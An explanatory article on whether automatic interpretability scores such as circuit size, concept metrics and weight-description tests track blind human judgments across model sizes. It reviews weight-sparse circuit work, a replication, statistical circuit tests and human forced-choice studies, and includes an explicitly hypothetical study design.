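# Testing interpretability scores against blind human judgments across model sizes

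## What it means to validate an interpretability score

An interpretability score is a number, computed without human judgment, that researchers use to estimate how understandable a neural network or part of it is. One score counts the connections in a piece of the network that carries out a single task. Another measures how accurately a written description of a part predicts when that part becomes active. Researchers validate a score by showing people the same parts of the network, recording how well they understand them, and comparing those results with the scores.

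These scores come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the internal workings of neural networks as well as their outputs. Networks learn their behaviour from data, so developers know how they trained a model but not what procedure it learned. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models do and what people know about how they do it. They warn that this gap may widen as models grow. An automatic score can show whether it widens only if a given value means the same thing in a small model as in a large one.

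### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. A neuron is one position in a layer, and it holds a single number, its activation, which the network recomputes for each input. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and found a neuron, which they named a "quote detector", whose activation is positive wherever a quotation mark opens a string. A channel is a comparable position elsewhere in the network, and "unit" means either a neuron or a channel.

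Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often look for features instead. A feature is a direction in a network's activations (a weighted combination of many neurons) that researchers treat as representing one concept. Suppose one neuron's activation rises for both French and legal text, while a second neuron's activation rises for French text and falls for legal text. Neither neuron has a single meaning, but their sum tracks French and their difference tracks legal language.

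A real layer has thousands of neurons, too many for anyone to find such combinations by eye. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for them automatically. It is a small additional network trained to represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. With a dictionary of 16,000 features, a sentence from a French contract might activate thirty, including one for French and one for legal language, and those thirty together would roughly reconstruct the original activations.

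A circuit is the subset of a model's nodes and connections (edges) that, according to the researchers who extracted it, carries out one task. In one of Gao and colleagues' tasks, a piece of code opens a string with a single or double quotation mark, and the model has to close it with the same kind. The circuit they found has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron, the quote detector, marks where the string opened. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head, a component that copies information from earlier positions in a text to later ones, then finds the marked position and copies the type of mark to the point where the model must choose the closing mark.

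Researchers obtain such a circuit by pruning, which means removing nodes until only those needed to reach a set task loss (a measure of error on the task) remain. In this study, removing a node meant freezing its activation at its average value. A neuron that tracks variable names can be removed because freezing it would not affect how well the model closes strings, but the quote detector has to stay because the model would fail at the task without it. The circuit size is the number of edges left at the end, here 9.

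Faithfulness is how closely an explanation or circuit matches what the full model computes. If the string circuit is faithful, the model should still close strings correctly when everything outside the circuit is frozen, and it should fail when only the circuit is deleted. Gao and colleagues found that their circuits passed both kinds of check, but they caution that freezing nodes at their averages measures faithfulness imperfectly. A faithful circuit can still be unreadable. They cite earlier work in which explaining a behaviour took thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges, more than anyone could hold in mind. An explanation can also be readable but unfaithful, as when a short, pleasing description of a neuron turns out to be wrong.

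### Understandability, score and human criterion

Papers use the word "interpretability" for three different things, which causes much confusion. The first is how understandable the model is, which is the property people care about. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. No instrument measures this property directly. It also depends on who is trying to understand the model, what training they have and how much time they are given.

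An interpretability score is a proxy for understandability that a program computes from the model. The human criterion is also a proxy, based on how people rate parts of the model or perform on a task when shown them. If the score counts edges, a circuit with 9 edges and an average rating of 6 out of 7 has a score of 9 and a criterion value of 6, but its understandability must still be inferred. The human criterion can be wrong, since people may feel that they follow a circuit and then mispredict what it does. It has more authority than the score only because it comes from the people whose understanding is at issue. Readability formulas for school texts need the same kind of validation. The formula uses syllable counts and sentence lengths, pupils take a comprehension test, and a publisher who wants to rely on the formula must first show that its results track the test results.

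Gao and colleagues distinguish circuit size from interpretability, calling it "only a proxy for interpretability". The distinction is easier to miss when researchers ask one language model to grade how understandable another is, because a grade on a five-point scale looks like a person's opinion. That grade is still a score and needs the same validation as a count of edges.

### Agreement within a model and between models

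An interpretability score can track human understanding within a model or between models. The within-model correlation measures how closely the score agrees with the human criterion across items from one model, so it shows whether people better understand the parts with better scores. A researcher choosing which circuits of a model to study by hand needs this kind of agreement. Anyone who argues that larger models are harder or easier to understand needs the between-model correlation, which compares each model's average score with its average on the human criterion.

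Neither implies the other. The invented numbers below are for three circuits from a small model and three from a large one, each rated from 1 (incomprehensible) to 7 (fully clear). If circuit size is a good score, circuits with fewer edges should get higher ratings.

| Case | Model | Edges in the three circuits | Ratings | Average edges | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | 10, 20, 30 | 6, 5, 4 | 20 | 5 |
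| A | Large | 5, 10, 15 | 5, 4, 3 | 10 | 4 |
| B | Small | 30, 40, 50 | 2, 3, 4 | 40 | 3 |
| B | Large | 5, 10, 15 | 4, 5, 6 | 10 | 5 |

In case A, ranking circuits by size matches people's ranking exactly within each model but reverses their ranking of the two models, since the large model has smaller circuits but lower ratings. This could happen if each node in the large model stood for a more abstract concept, so that ten edges there were harder to follow than twenty in the small model. In case B, ranking by size gives the right order for the models but the wrong order for the circuits within each model. This could happen if the large model were cleaner throughout, while the larger circuits within each model belonged to tasks with explicit steps that people find easy to follow.

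Pooling all six circuits hides the difference. The pooled correlation between number of edges and ratings is about −0.32 in case A and −0.47 in case B. Both are negative, as they should be for a good score, but the correlation is stronger in case B, where circuit size ranks each model's circuits in the wrong order.

A circuit's score is its model's average score plus the circuit's difference from that average, and its rating can be split the same way. The within-model correlation depends only on the differences and the between-model correlation only on the averages, so knowing one doesn't constrain the other.

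Published validations often supply only the first kind. *RouterInterp* (2026) reports a check of an automatic scorer for "experts", the specialised sub-networks among which some language models divide their work. Two people and a language model independently labelled the same 150 text examples, all from one layer of gpt-oss-20b. The language model agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other. This gives some reason to use the scorer in that layer, but not to compare a model of 20 billion parameters with one of 200 billion. Such comparisons also need a defensible average because, as *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) states, a model's interpretability is a property of all its features, and people can judge only a sample of them.

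### Olah's curve and the dispute over model size

The best-known guess about how understandability changes with size is a hand-drawn curve by Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI. It appears in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post giving Evan Hubinger's understanding of Olah's opinions. The curve plots interpretability against model strength, and it falls, rises and falls again. Very simple models such as linear regression are easy to interpret because people can read their coefficients. Somewhat stronger models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused substitutes. The concepts become crisper with more capacity, and Olah had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected interpretability to fall again around human-level performance, as models moved on to concepts that were still crisp but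 alien to people. Hubinger thought this last drop might appear only because the curve assumes that a human interprets the model unaided.

A later forum post, *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, named after the dip in the curve, records an objection by Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher. Tiny image models had proved very hard to interpret, but among transformers, the type of network behind current language models, those with a single layer are easier to understand than large ones. The post raises the possibility that this still fits the curve, if all present language models are on the first downward slope. A weakness of the sketch is that neither axis has units, so one can place almost any set of models on whichever slope suits the observation. A commenter proposed a different vertical axis, the total amount of a model's capability that people can explain rather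 than the share of it. A tiny transformer would rank high on the share but low on the total, because it does so little.

Olah replied in the same thread that people should not take the graph too seriously. He had made it for a talk in about 2017 to express a vague intuition, and he described the observations behind it as qualitative and unsystematic. He found that a model without hidden layers that reads handwritten digits is easy to understand, while one with a single hidden layer is very hard. Large convolutional models are perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet is noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 is easier still. He also listed competing explanations for the pattern. Weak models may overfit, memorising peculiarities of their training data, or they may rely more on superposition, which packs more features into a layer than it has neurons. Alternatively, the pattern may be a quirk of vision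 models. For language models, he suspected that superposition was the main factor.

Which of these explanations is correct matters to anyone building a score. If superposition changes with model size, individual neurons could become harder to interpret while the features an SAE extracts stay just as clear. In that case, a score based on neurons would show a trend that a score based on features would not.

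Later systematic studies have not settled whether larger models are more interpretable. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested human participants and found no gain in interpretability from larger models. Gao and colleagues relied on a score instead of human judgments, and found that larger weight-sparse models offer a better trade-off between capability and circuit size.

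### Guide Labs' scaling claim

*Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), from the company Guide Labs, makes the most direct claim that size helps. It presents four measures of interpretability that all improve as training compute increases, contrary to what the company calls the prevailing expectation that larger models are harder to interpret. The claim covers only models that Guide Labs built for the purpose. In these models, a "concept module" between the main body of the network and its output splits the internal representation into three parts: concepts from a fixed library of more than 33,000, further concepts discovered during training, and a remainder.

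Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's technical report, define the measures. Concept loss is the error in detecting the library's concepts in new text. Concept independence loss is the statistical overlap between the library part and the discovered part. Concept contribution is the share of a prediction that comes from the two concept parts and not from the remainder. Known concept alignment is how well the words that a concept's direction makes more likely fit the concept's name. For each measure *m* they fitted a curve against training compute *C*,

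*m*(*C*) = *e* ± *A* *C*^(−*β*),

where *e* is the value that the measure approaches with unlimited compute, *A* sets the distance from it and *β* the speed of approach. All four measures moved in the favourable direction in both of the model families tested, and the curves accounted for between 49% and 75% of the variation among training checkpoints. The fits to small models also predicted the alignment of the company's largest model, Steerling-8B, fairly well: 3.87 on a five-point scale, against a measured 3.77.

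No human judgment supports the trend. A program computes the first three measures from activations and labels. Training also directly minimizes concept loss and independence loss, so their improvement shows that the training method keeps working in larger models, but it does not show that people find those models easier to follow. Alignment is the measure closest to human understanding, and training does not target it directly. A language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, scores alignment by rating how well the words match the concept name from 1 to 5. The same model also wrote the names of the library's concepts.

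Madsen and colleagues did run a careful human study, but it tested the names of the library's concepts. They took 100 concepts and listed, for each, the words unusually common in texts tagged with it. Nine annotators first wrote their own names for these lists. Eight annotators then rated candidate names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing which came from the language model, which from other people and which were decoys. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, the human ones 3.50 and the two main kinds of decoy 2.72 and 2.08. This is good evidence that the library's names make sense to people. However, the word lists came from a collection of texts, and the annotators saw nothing from inside any of the trained models, so their ratings cannot show whether understandability rises with model size. Madsen and colleagues argue that the study justifies using a language model instead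 of human judges to measure alignment. But they also write that whether the library's concepts are genuinely human-interpretable "cannot be settled by an LLM judge", and the same caution applies to the alignment scores.

Even in the scores themselves, the trend is less smooth than the headline suggests. Steerling-8B's independence loss, where lower is better, was 1.55. That beats the 2.16 predicted from compute alone, and the company presents it as a pleasant surprise. But a second fit, which treats model size and amount of data separately and explains more of the variation, had predicted 0.62, so the result was worse than that fit predicted. The loss also rose sharply in the final third of the model's main training run, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to their training schedule. The claim may still prove right for models of this design, but so far it rests on comparing scores between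 models, and those scores haven't been checked against human judgments at any model size.

### An invented study

The study described here is a hypothetical example of a test that could supply the missing criterion. Nobody has run it, and any results attributed to it are made up.

The imaginary researchers have four language models of different sizes, with the same design and training data. They take 30 circuits from each model, 120 in all, each pruned to the same task loss. Their score is circuit size, the number of edges left after pruning. Six raters judge how well they can understand each circuit, and these judgments are the human criterion. The researchers want to know whether smaller circuits are easier for people to understand, first among the 30 circuits of each model and then across the four models.

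The within-model claim can be tested on much more data than the between-model claim. Each model provides 30 circuits, and the four models show whether the pattern repeats. The between-model claim rests on four pairs of averages. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so a score that ranked the models at random would still match the human ranking exactly about 4% of the time. Adding circuits would make each average more precise, but only adding models would provide more than four points to compare.

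## Circuit size, a score that still needs the test

The invented study takes its score from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who published it in November 2025 to support the claim that weight-sparse language models are easier to understand than ordinary ones. They trained the models and wrote a set of small tasks. A program then pruned each model separately for each task, and the score is the average number of edges that remained.

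### From a trained model to a number

In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, each neuron exchanges information with thousands of others, and almost every weight (the strength of one connection) is nonzero. Gao and colleagues made most weights zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after every training step. They started with a dense model and tightened the limit over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They trained the models, which follow the design of OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, on Python code written by larger language models.

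The team then wrote 20 tasks by hand. In each, the model is given a piece of Python and chooses between two continuations. In one task, it must decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. In another, it must choose between `.add` and `+=` based on whether a variable holds a set or a string. In a third, it must use a file's name to decide whether a program should open the file for reading or for writing.

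For each task, pruning looks for the smallest set of nodes with which the model still reaches a task loss of 0.15. Each node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a single point at which a layer reads from or writes to the stream of numbers between layers. Every node has a switch that, when off, freezes it at its average (mean ablation). An optimiser adjusts all the switches together to minimise a weighted sum of the task loss and the number of nodes left on, and a final search finds the number of nodes at which the loss is exactly 0.15. A loss of 0.15 means the circuit gives the right continuation a probability of roughly 86%, since e^(−0.15) ≈ 0.86. Guessing between the two continuations would give a loss of 0.69.

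The optimiser counts nodes, but the score is the number of edges, here the nonzero weights between surviving nodes. Gao and colleagues write that pruning edges directly would be better, and they found that their algorithm often leaves nodes that a person can remove without harm. The edge count is therefore an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit, and how close it is to that size depends on how well the optimiser did.

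A model's score is the geometric mean of its edge counts, which is the twentieth root of the product of its 20 counts. Suppose a model had only three tasks, with circuits of 9, 30 and 300 edges. The product is 81,000 and its cube root is about 43, while the arithmetic mean is 113. Doubling the largest circuit to 600 edges would raise the arithmetic mean to 213, but doubling the smallest to 18 would raise it only to 116. Either change would raise the geometric mean to about 55, because it depends on proportional changes. Using it therefore assumes that people find a circuit's growth from 9 to 18 edges as great a loss of clarity as growth from 300 to 600, though a reader might well notice the first change and be unable to follow the larger circuit even at 300 edges.

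### What the score shows across models

The main comparison is between a sparse and a dense model with equal pretraining loss, meaning they predict ordinary training text equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller, and the gap was similar at every task loss Gao and colleagues tried.

Gao and colleagues also widened the sparse models while keeping the number of layers the same. When the number of nonzero weights stayed constant, wider models predicted text better and had smaller circuits. Removing nonzero weights from a model of fixed total size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. These models had between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues say that going beyond tens of millions while keeping the models interpretable remains a challenge, and that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models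 of similar ability.

Some of the improvement with size may be close to automatic. As Gao and colleagues note, a wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has fewer of them per neuron. A circuit with a given number of nodes will then tend to have fewer edges, whether or not the nodes are easier to understand. An informal post about the project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, states that weight sparsity "naturally implies circuit sparsity" if neurons and channels are taken as the features. Training therefore pushes towards what the score measures, much as Guide Labs' training directly minimised two of the company's four measures. The 16-fold gap is therefore good evidence that the training method works, but weaker evidence about human understanding.

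The appendix to the same paper contains a second score, which partly conflicts with the first. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a node is easier to explain if it is only on or off, because nobody has to explain why it was on to a particular degree. They replaced every node in a circuit with a two-valued version and measured how much the task loss suffered. The results were noisy, but larger total size generally helped on this score too. Allowing more nonzero weights made circuits larger, and so worse by edge count, but easier to reduce to on-off nodes. The two scores therefore favor different levels of sparsity, and only people's performance could show which score to follow. The on-off score also has a weakness, since some nodes that the team understood well take three values, for code outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

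Differences other than size also affect circuits. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared three types of circuit in six publicly available models and found that the kind of attention predicted a circuit's shape more reliably than the number of parameters. In models with grouped-query attention, where several attention heads share some of their weights, circuits were concentrated in one or two heads. In models of comparable size with standard multi-head attention, circuits were diffuse and changed with the input. Anyone who compared a small model of one kind with a large model of the other would therefore mistake an effect of design for an effect of size. Gao and colleagues also found that training on more text usually improved prediction but enlarged the circuits. The invented study avoids both problems by giving its four models the same design and training data.

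### Three circuits that people read

Besides counting edges, Gao and colleagues interpreted circuits by hand for three tasks in two models, which took about one researcher-day per circuit. They checked their descriptions of individual nodes by changing activations and watching the output. They chose these tasks because they seemed simple.

Their best result concerns the circuit for nested lists, in which one channel detects opening brackets. An attention head averages that channel's output over all the preceding text to measure nesting depth. A second head compares the depth with a threshold, which determines whether the model writes one closing bracket or two. If this account is right, an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close a flat list twice. A very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list only once.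 Both errors occurred, the second in the full, unpruned model. Successful predictions of this kind meet Sharkey and colleagues' demanding definition of understanding.

The team is confident about the string-closing circuit, which has 9 edges, but only "reasonably confident" about the bracket circuit, even though that one has just 4 edges in its simplified form. The circuit that tracks a variable's type did not separate into individually interpretable parts, and the team explains it only partially. OpenAI's summary for a general audience, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), also says that circuits for more complicated behaviours are harder to explain completely.

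None of this tests whether smaller circuits are easier to understand. That would take circuits of widely varying size and a record of how well people understood each one. The three circuits studied already looked simple and offer almost no variation, and nobody tried to read the dense model's much larger circuits, which people should fail to understand if the score is right. The reading was not blind either. Achyuta Rajaram, the team member who interpreted the circuits, had also improved the pruning algorithm and written many of the tasks, so he knew the models, the score and the hypothesis. There was no second reader to check his judgment. The team also cleaned up the circuits before describing them, removing leftover nodes and, in the bracket circuit, merging parts that seemed redundant, so the circuits they described were simpler than the ones whose size the program had counted.

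The team acknowledges much of this in its paper, which lists the definition of interpretability among the limitations, says that compact circuits do "not fully capture intuitive notions of interpretability", and suggests that the hand analysis could inspire a better metric. But the paper's chart has "interpretability" in brackets on the axis for circuit size, and OpenAI's summary introduces the same chart as a plot of "interpretability versus capability". A reader who sees only the chart would mistake circuit size for interpretability itself.

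### The replication and its nonsense task

A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, through which the AI company Anthropic supports outside researchers, rebuilt the whole method and tested it on simple English stories. The replication measured circuit size in nodes rather than edges and used three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and deciding whether a sentence should end with a question mark. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the question-mark task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

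The researcher then tested whether the circuits existed before pruning. One experiment changed the "correct" answer to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The model would not have learned this rule from any story, yet pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, and the researcher found it somewhat reassuring that the nonsense circuit was at least larger. But if 30 nodes are enough for a rule the model never learned, the optimiser may also have partly constructed the small circuits it finds for real tasks.

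Closer inspection of the real tasks supported the suspicion. In the full model, one attention head attends from the end of the sentence to the name, as expected. In the pruned circuit, the same head spreads its attention evenly over all the words, and the circuit works only because the surviving nodes respond to names and little else. Pruning also changed what some nodes respond to. One node is active on male names in the full model but on female names, with the opposite sign, in the pruned circuit. Another separates questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the full model. A rater who studied either node in the circuit would form a clear but mistaken idea of what it does in the full model.

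The result most relevant to the score came from repeating the pruning 100 times with different random starting points. All the training sentences contained one male and one female name, and the right pronoun matched the first. A circuit could therefore get them right either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender, and the full model must have been using something like it, because it got 81% of same-gender sentences right. Of the 100 runs, 77 reached the target loss of 0.15, but many of those produced circuits that used the second rule and gave almost no probability to the right pronoun in same-gender sentences. So two circuits pruned from the same model to the same target loss can use different algorithms, and counting their edges would not reveal the difference.

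Some technical choices changed the measured circuit size. Transformers rescale their activations before the final output, and pruning shrinks those activations, so the rescaling amplifies the little signal a small circuit contributes. When the researcher fixed the rescaling at the full model's values, circuits became much larger at the same loss. For ablation, the replication set inactive nodes to zero, because this usually gave smaller circuits than the averages that Gao and colleagues used. With averages, the simple pronoun task would have needed about 100 nodes instead of about 10. The measuring procedure alone caused this difference, which is nearly as large as the one between sparse and dense models in the original study, though the units differ.

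These findings do not fully apply to the original circuits. The researcher later suspected that averages might have given more faithful results than zeros, and said that the evidence counts against the pruning algorithm but leaves open whether weight-sparse training is promising. However, Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits, which passed the deletion check, do not fully pass causal scrubbing. This stricter check replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with values it took on other inputs, instead of one fixed average, and also requires that any two values with the same claimed meaning be interchangeable. In early trials, the team found even the first requirement much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

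In the comments on the replication, a researcher who works on splitting models into simpler components reported similar problems and offered an explanation. With enough nodes to choose from, an optimiser can switch off groups of important nodes whose effects happen to cancel, and so reach almost any result with very few nodes left. The commenter recommended switching off random subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, or subsets that an adversary picks to do the most damage. A circuit that survives this cannot depend on a single cancellation. The adversary needs limits, because without them it could exploit noise to break even a faithful circuit.

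A second exchange concerned earlier work in which masking alone made networks with random weights perform well on vision tasks. One commenter thought this was just the "lottery ticket" hypothesis, which says that large untrained networks contain small parts capable of learning a task well. The commenter argued that enough random scraps of metal will include a usable screw, but a screw's shape is still informative about its purpose. The replication's author replied that lottery tickets are trained after they are selected, whereas the parts in the vision work were not, and the commenter conceded. The distinction matters because pruning also selects parts without training them.

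### Statistical tests of circuits

Such doubts can be turned into formal tests. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set out three properties of an ideal circuit and a test for each:

- Equivalence: on random examples of the task, the circuit should outperform the full model about as often as the full model outperforms the circuit.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of the remaining network should carry no information about the full model's performance.
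- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit.

They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier research. Two came from models that researchers had built from a written program, so the true circuits were known, and the tests gave the expected results. The other four came from trained transformers. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the tests of independence and minimality, one for completing the documentation of Python functions passed only minimality, and the remaining two failed all three tests. Both come from GPT-2 small and are among the standard examples in the field. One identifies the indirect object of a sentence, and about 20% of its edges could be removed with little effect. The other picks a year later than a given one, and about half of its edges were unnecessary. A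 size score based on the published version of that circuit would be about twice as high as necessary, even though the model is the same.

Shi and colleagues also devised more lenient tests, which compare a circuit with randomly assembled ones, and the discovered circuits did better on these. The two from GPT-2 small were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they are not arbitrary. But with one method of replacing deleted activations, removing the whole model oddly did less damage than removing the circuit alone. They conclude that damage after deletion is not enough to establish a circuit's quality. This also weakens the deletion check in the weight-sparse study.

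Comparing a pruned circuit with random ones is a weak test, because only the pruned circuit was optimised. A fairer test, suggested by the nonsense task, would be to prune the same model for several meaningless rules and check whether circuits for real tasks are reliably smaller. In the replication, the ratio of real to nonsense circuit size was about one to three, but this came from a single meaningless rule.

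*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) recommends judging a circuit at a series of sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges up to all of them. Researchers should choose the sizes before the final evaluation and report what they are counting. They should also check separately whether the circuit agrees with the model where the model is right and where it is wrong, since a good average can hide disagreement on individual predictions. Using a series of sizes would replace the single circuit-size score at a loss of 0.15 with a curve, and show whether the ranking of two models depends on the cut-off.

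### Describing single weights

If sparse models are easier to understand, other measures should show it too. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights instead of circuits and tested whether a short description can be used to predict when a given weight matters. They set the weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and showed those places to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions as small Python functions. One successful function, for a weight in Gao and colleagues' model, checks whether the current word is "import" or "from".

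To score a description *f*, they removed the weight everywhere except where *f* is true and measured how much of the lost performance came back:

recovery(*f*) = 1 − (*L*_f − *L*_0) / (*L*_∅ − *L*_0).

Here *L*_0 is the loss of the intact model, *L*_∅ the loss without the weight, and *L*_f the loss with the weight restored only where *f* holds. The inverse is the same calculation for the places where *f* is false. A good description has high recovery and a low inverse, so its score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. A weight counts as interpretable if its best description scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. The second condition excludes empty descriptions such as "always".

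The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed on text the language model had not seen. The stricter column requires a reliably high average over ten separate samples of text.

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Anthropic Fellows replication, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Anthropic Fellows replication, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
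| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The ICML 2026 version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which corresponds to the more lenient column. The four models ranked in the same order whichever of four language models wrote the descriptions, but the percentages shifted by up to 30 points.

This is useful support for the sparse models because it doesn't depend on pruning, so the replication's objections don't apply. But it is still a score, since a program decides whether a weight is interpretable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim present the absence of manual inspection as an advantage of the method. They also point out that a description specifies when a weight matters, not what it computes. Most of the descriptions concern one word or its immediate neighbours, and none tracks a state such as being inside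 an open string, which the string-closing circuit has to do. Someone could have a correct description of all 9 of that circuit's edges and still not understand how it works.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) made a small model of children's stories sparse in another way, by letting only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer be active at a time. They traced a circuit of 11 neurons that predicts the word "eat" after a sentence about a hungry boy, and described it as a human-readable program based on their own reading. For 14 of 15 further sentences, at most 50 neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of the model's confidence in its prediction, and the median circuit had 12. Comparing this median with the 12 nodes of the string-closing circuit is not a meaningful way to rank the two models, because the median counts only neurons and each of these circuits explains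 one sentence, not a whole task.

### The missing test

A search of arXiv, the main repository for papers in this field, found no blind human test of circuit size as of autumn 2026. Cost is one likely reason. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) notes that researchers often treat human judgment as the gold standard, but that it is impractical at the scale of automated research. It therefore compares an automated system's explanations with those human researchers published in six circuit studies. This saves labour, but published explanations come from circuits that somebody managed to explain, so they reveal little about circuits people cannot follow. Barez and colleagues recommend tests with human participants but warn that they are expensive. They add that expertise can distort the results, because an explanation clear to an interpretability researcher may be opaque to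 a specialist in another field, and vice versa.

At one day per circuit, the pace of the original hand analysis, each of the six raters in the invented study would need 120 working days, or about half a year of full-time reading, to get through all 120 circuits. A feasible test needs a task that takes minutes, and a rater who likes a tidy diagram but doesn't understand the circuit should not be able to do well on it.

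## Choosing what people are asked to judge

To measure how well a person understands a circuit, researchers can ask the person to rate its clarity, describe in writing what it does, or predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, or they can time how long the person takes to reach a correct account. These four methods can produce different results for the same circuit, so a score might pass the test with one task and fail it with another.

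### Ratings, descriptions, predictions and times

A rating takes seconds and works for any kind of item, but it measures how well people feel they understand something, and each person has to decide what the numbers mean. A specific question leaves less to taste than "How clear is this?" For *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), 100 paid participants from the website Prolific rated explanations of neurons from 1 to 5 by how many of the concepts in them were precise and relevant, from none to all. But ratings can still differ from what people are able to do. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues asked participants how intuitive they found synthetic pictures meant to show what a unit responds to. The ratings varied widely and averaged near neutral,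 yet the same participants correctly predicted a unit's response 82% of the time with the help of such pictures.

A written description gives the most information, because it can reveal a misunderstanding that nobody thought to test for. But grading it requires a correct account of the circuit for comparison, which researchers rarely have. A lenient grader might also accept a vague description from someone with no idea how the circuit works. For example, "it deals with quotation marks" is true of the string-closing circuit but doesn't explain how it works.

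Asking people to predict a model's output comes closest to testing understanding as Sharkey and colleagues define it. Running the model supplies the right answers, so the grading doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But people can understand a model and still predict it badly. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues with 1,250 lay people. Participants estimated a model's output better when it used two input features instead of eight and displayed its weights. This may not show that smaller models are clearer, because the model was linear and participants with two features simply had fewer multiplications to get wrong.

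People can also predict correctly without understanding if the task offers a shortcut. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023) describes an experiment designed to prevent one such shortcut, comparing the networks' outputs. Participants saw explanations of three networks and had to choose the one that would be most accurate on new data. All three networks made the same predictions on the same inputs, for different reasons, so only the explanations could help participants choose. The researchers also asked the same participants 13 questions about how well they felt they understood the explanations and how far they accepted and trusted them.

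Response time measures effort, and it is informative only when the answer is right. Borowski and colleagues found that people who answered correctly were about 3.7 seconds faster with natural photographs than with synthetic pictures, which agrees with their higher accuracy on the photographs. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) reports a later experiment with the opposite pattern. People answered fastest when they had no explanatory pictures, presumably because they had little to look at, but they were also least accurate. With circuits, some people will never reach a correct account and so will have no time to record. Leaving them out would make the hardest circuits look easier than they are.

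### The two-alternative forced choice

Most of the human evidence on single units comes from a prediction task that Borowski and colleagues introduced. In this two-alternative forced choice, a person picks which of two inputs activates a unit more strongly, so guessing is right 50% of the time. Their units were channels of the image classifier InceptionV1. Participants saw nine pictures that activate a channel strongly on one side of the screen and nine that activate it weakly on the other. Two new photographs appeared in the middle, one from each end of the channel's range, and participants picked the one they expected to activate the channel strongly.

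People were right 92% of the time when the reference pictures were natural photographs and 82% of the time when they were synthetic. A program generates the synthetic pictures by adjusting an image until the channel's activation is as high or as low as possible. Without reference pictures, people scored close to chance. These figures are upper limits, because Borowski and colleagues chose new photographs with extreme activations to make the task easy. They also reported that three participants had relied heavily on the weakly activating pictures, and that they were often surprised that people had found the right answer and could not explain why.

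In their 2021 experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues made the task more like a test of cause and effect. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different place. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. They scored 60% without reference pictures and between 66% and 68% with them, regardless of the kind of reference picture. Simple rules that don't depend on the unit, such as choosing the copy in which the main object is still visible, reached 63%, so more than half of people's advantage over guessing required no knowledge of the unit.

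In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel used the original forced choice to compare whole models. More than 1,900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, gave over 130,000 responses about 767 randomly drawn units from nine models. About 76,000 responses passed the quality checks. The smallest model was InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet), with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The training sets ranged from about a million images to 400 million.

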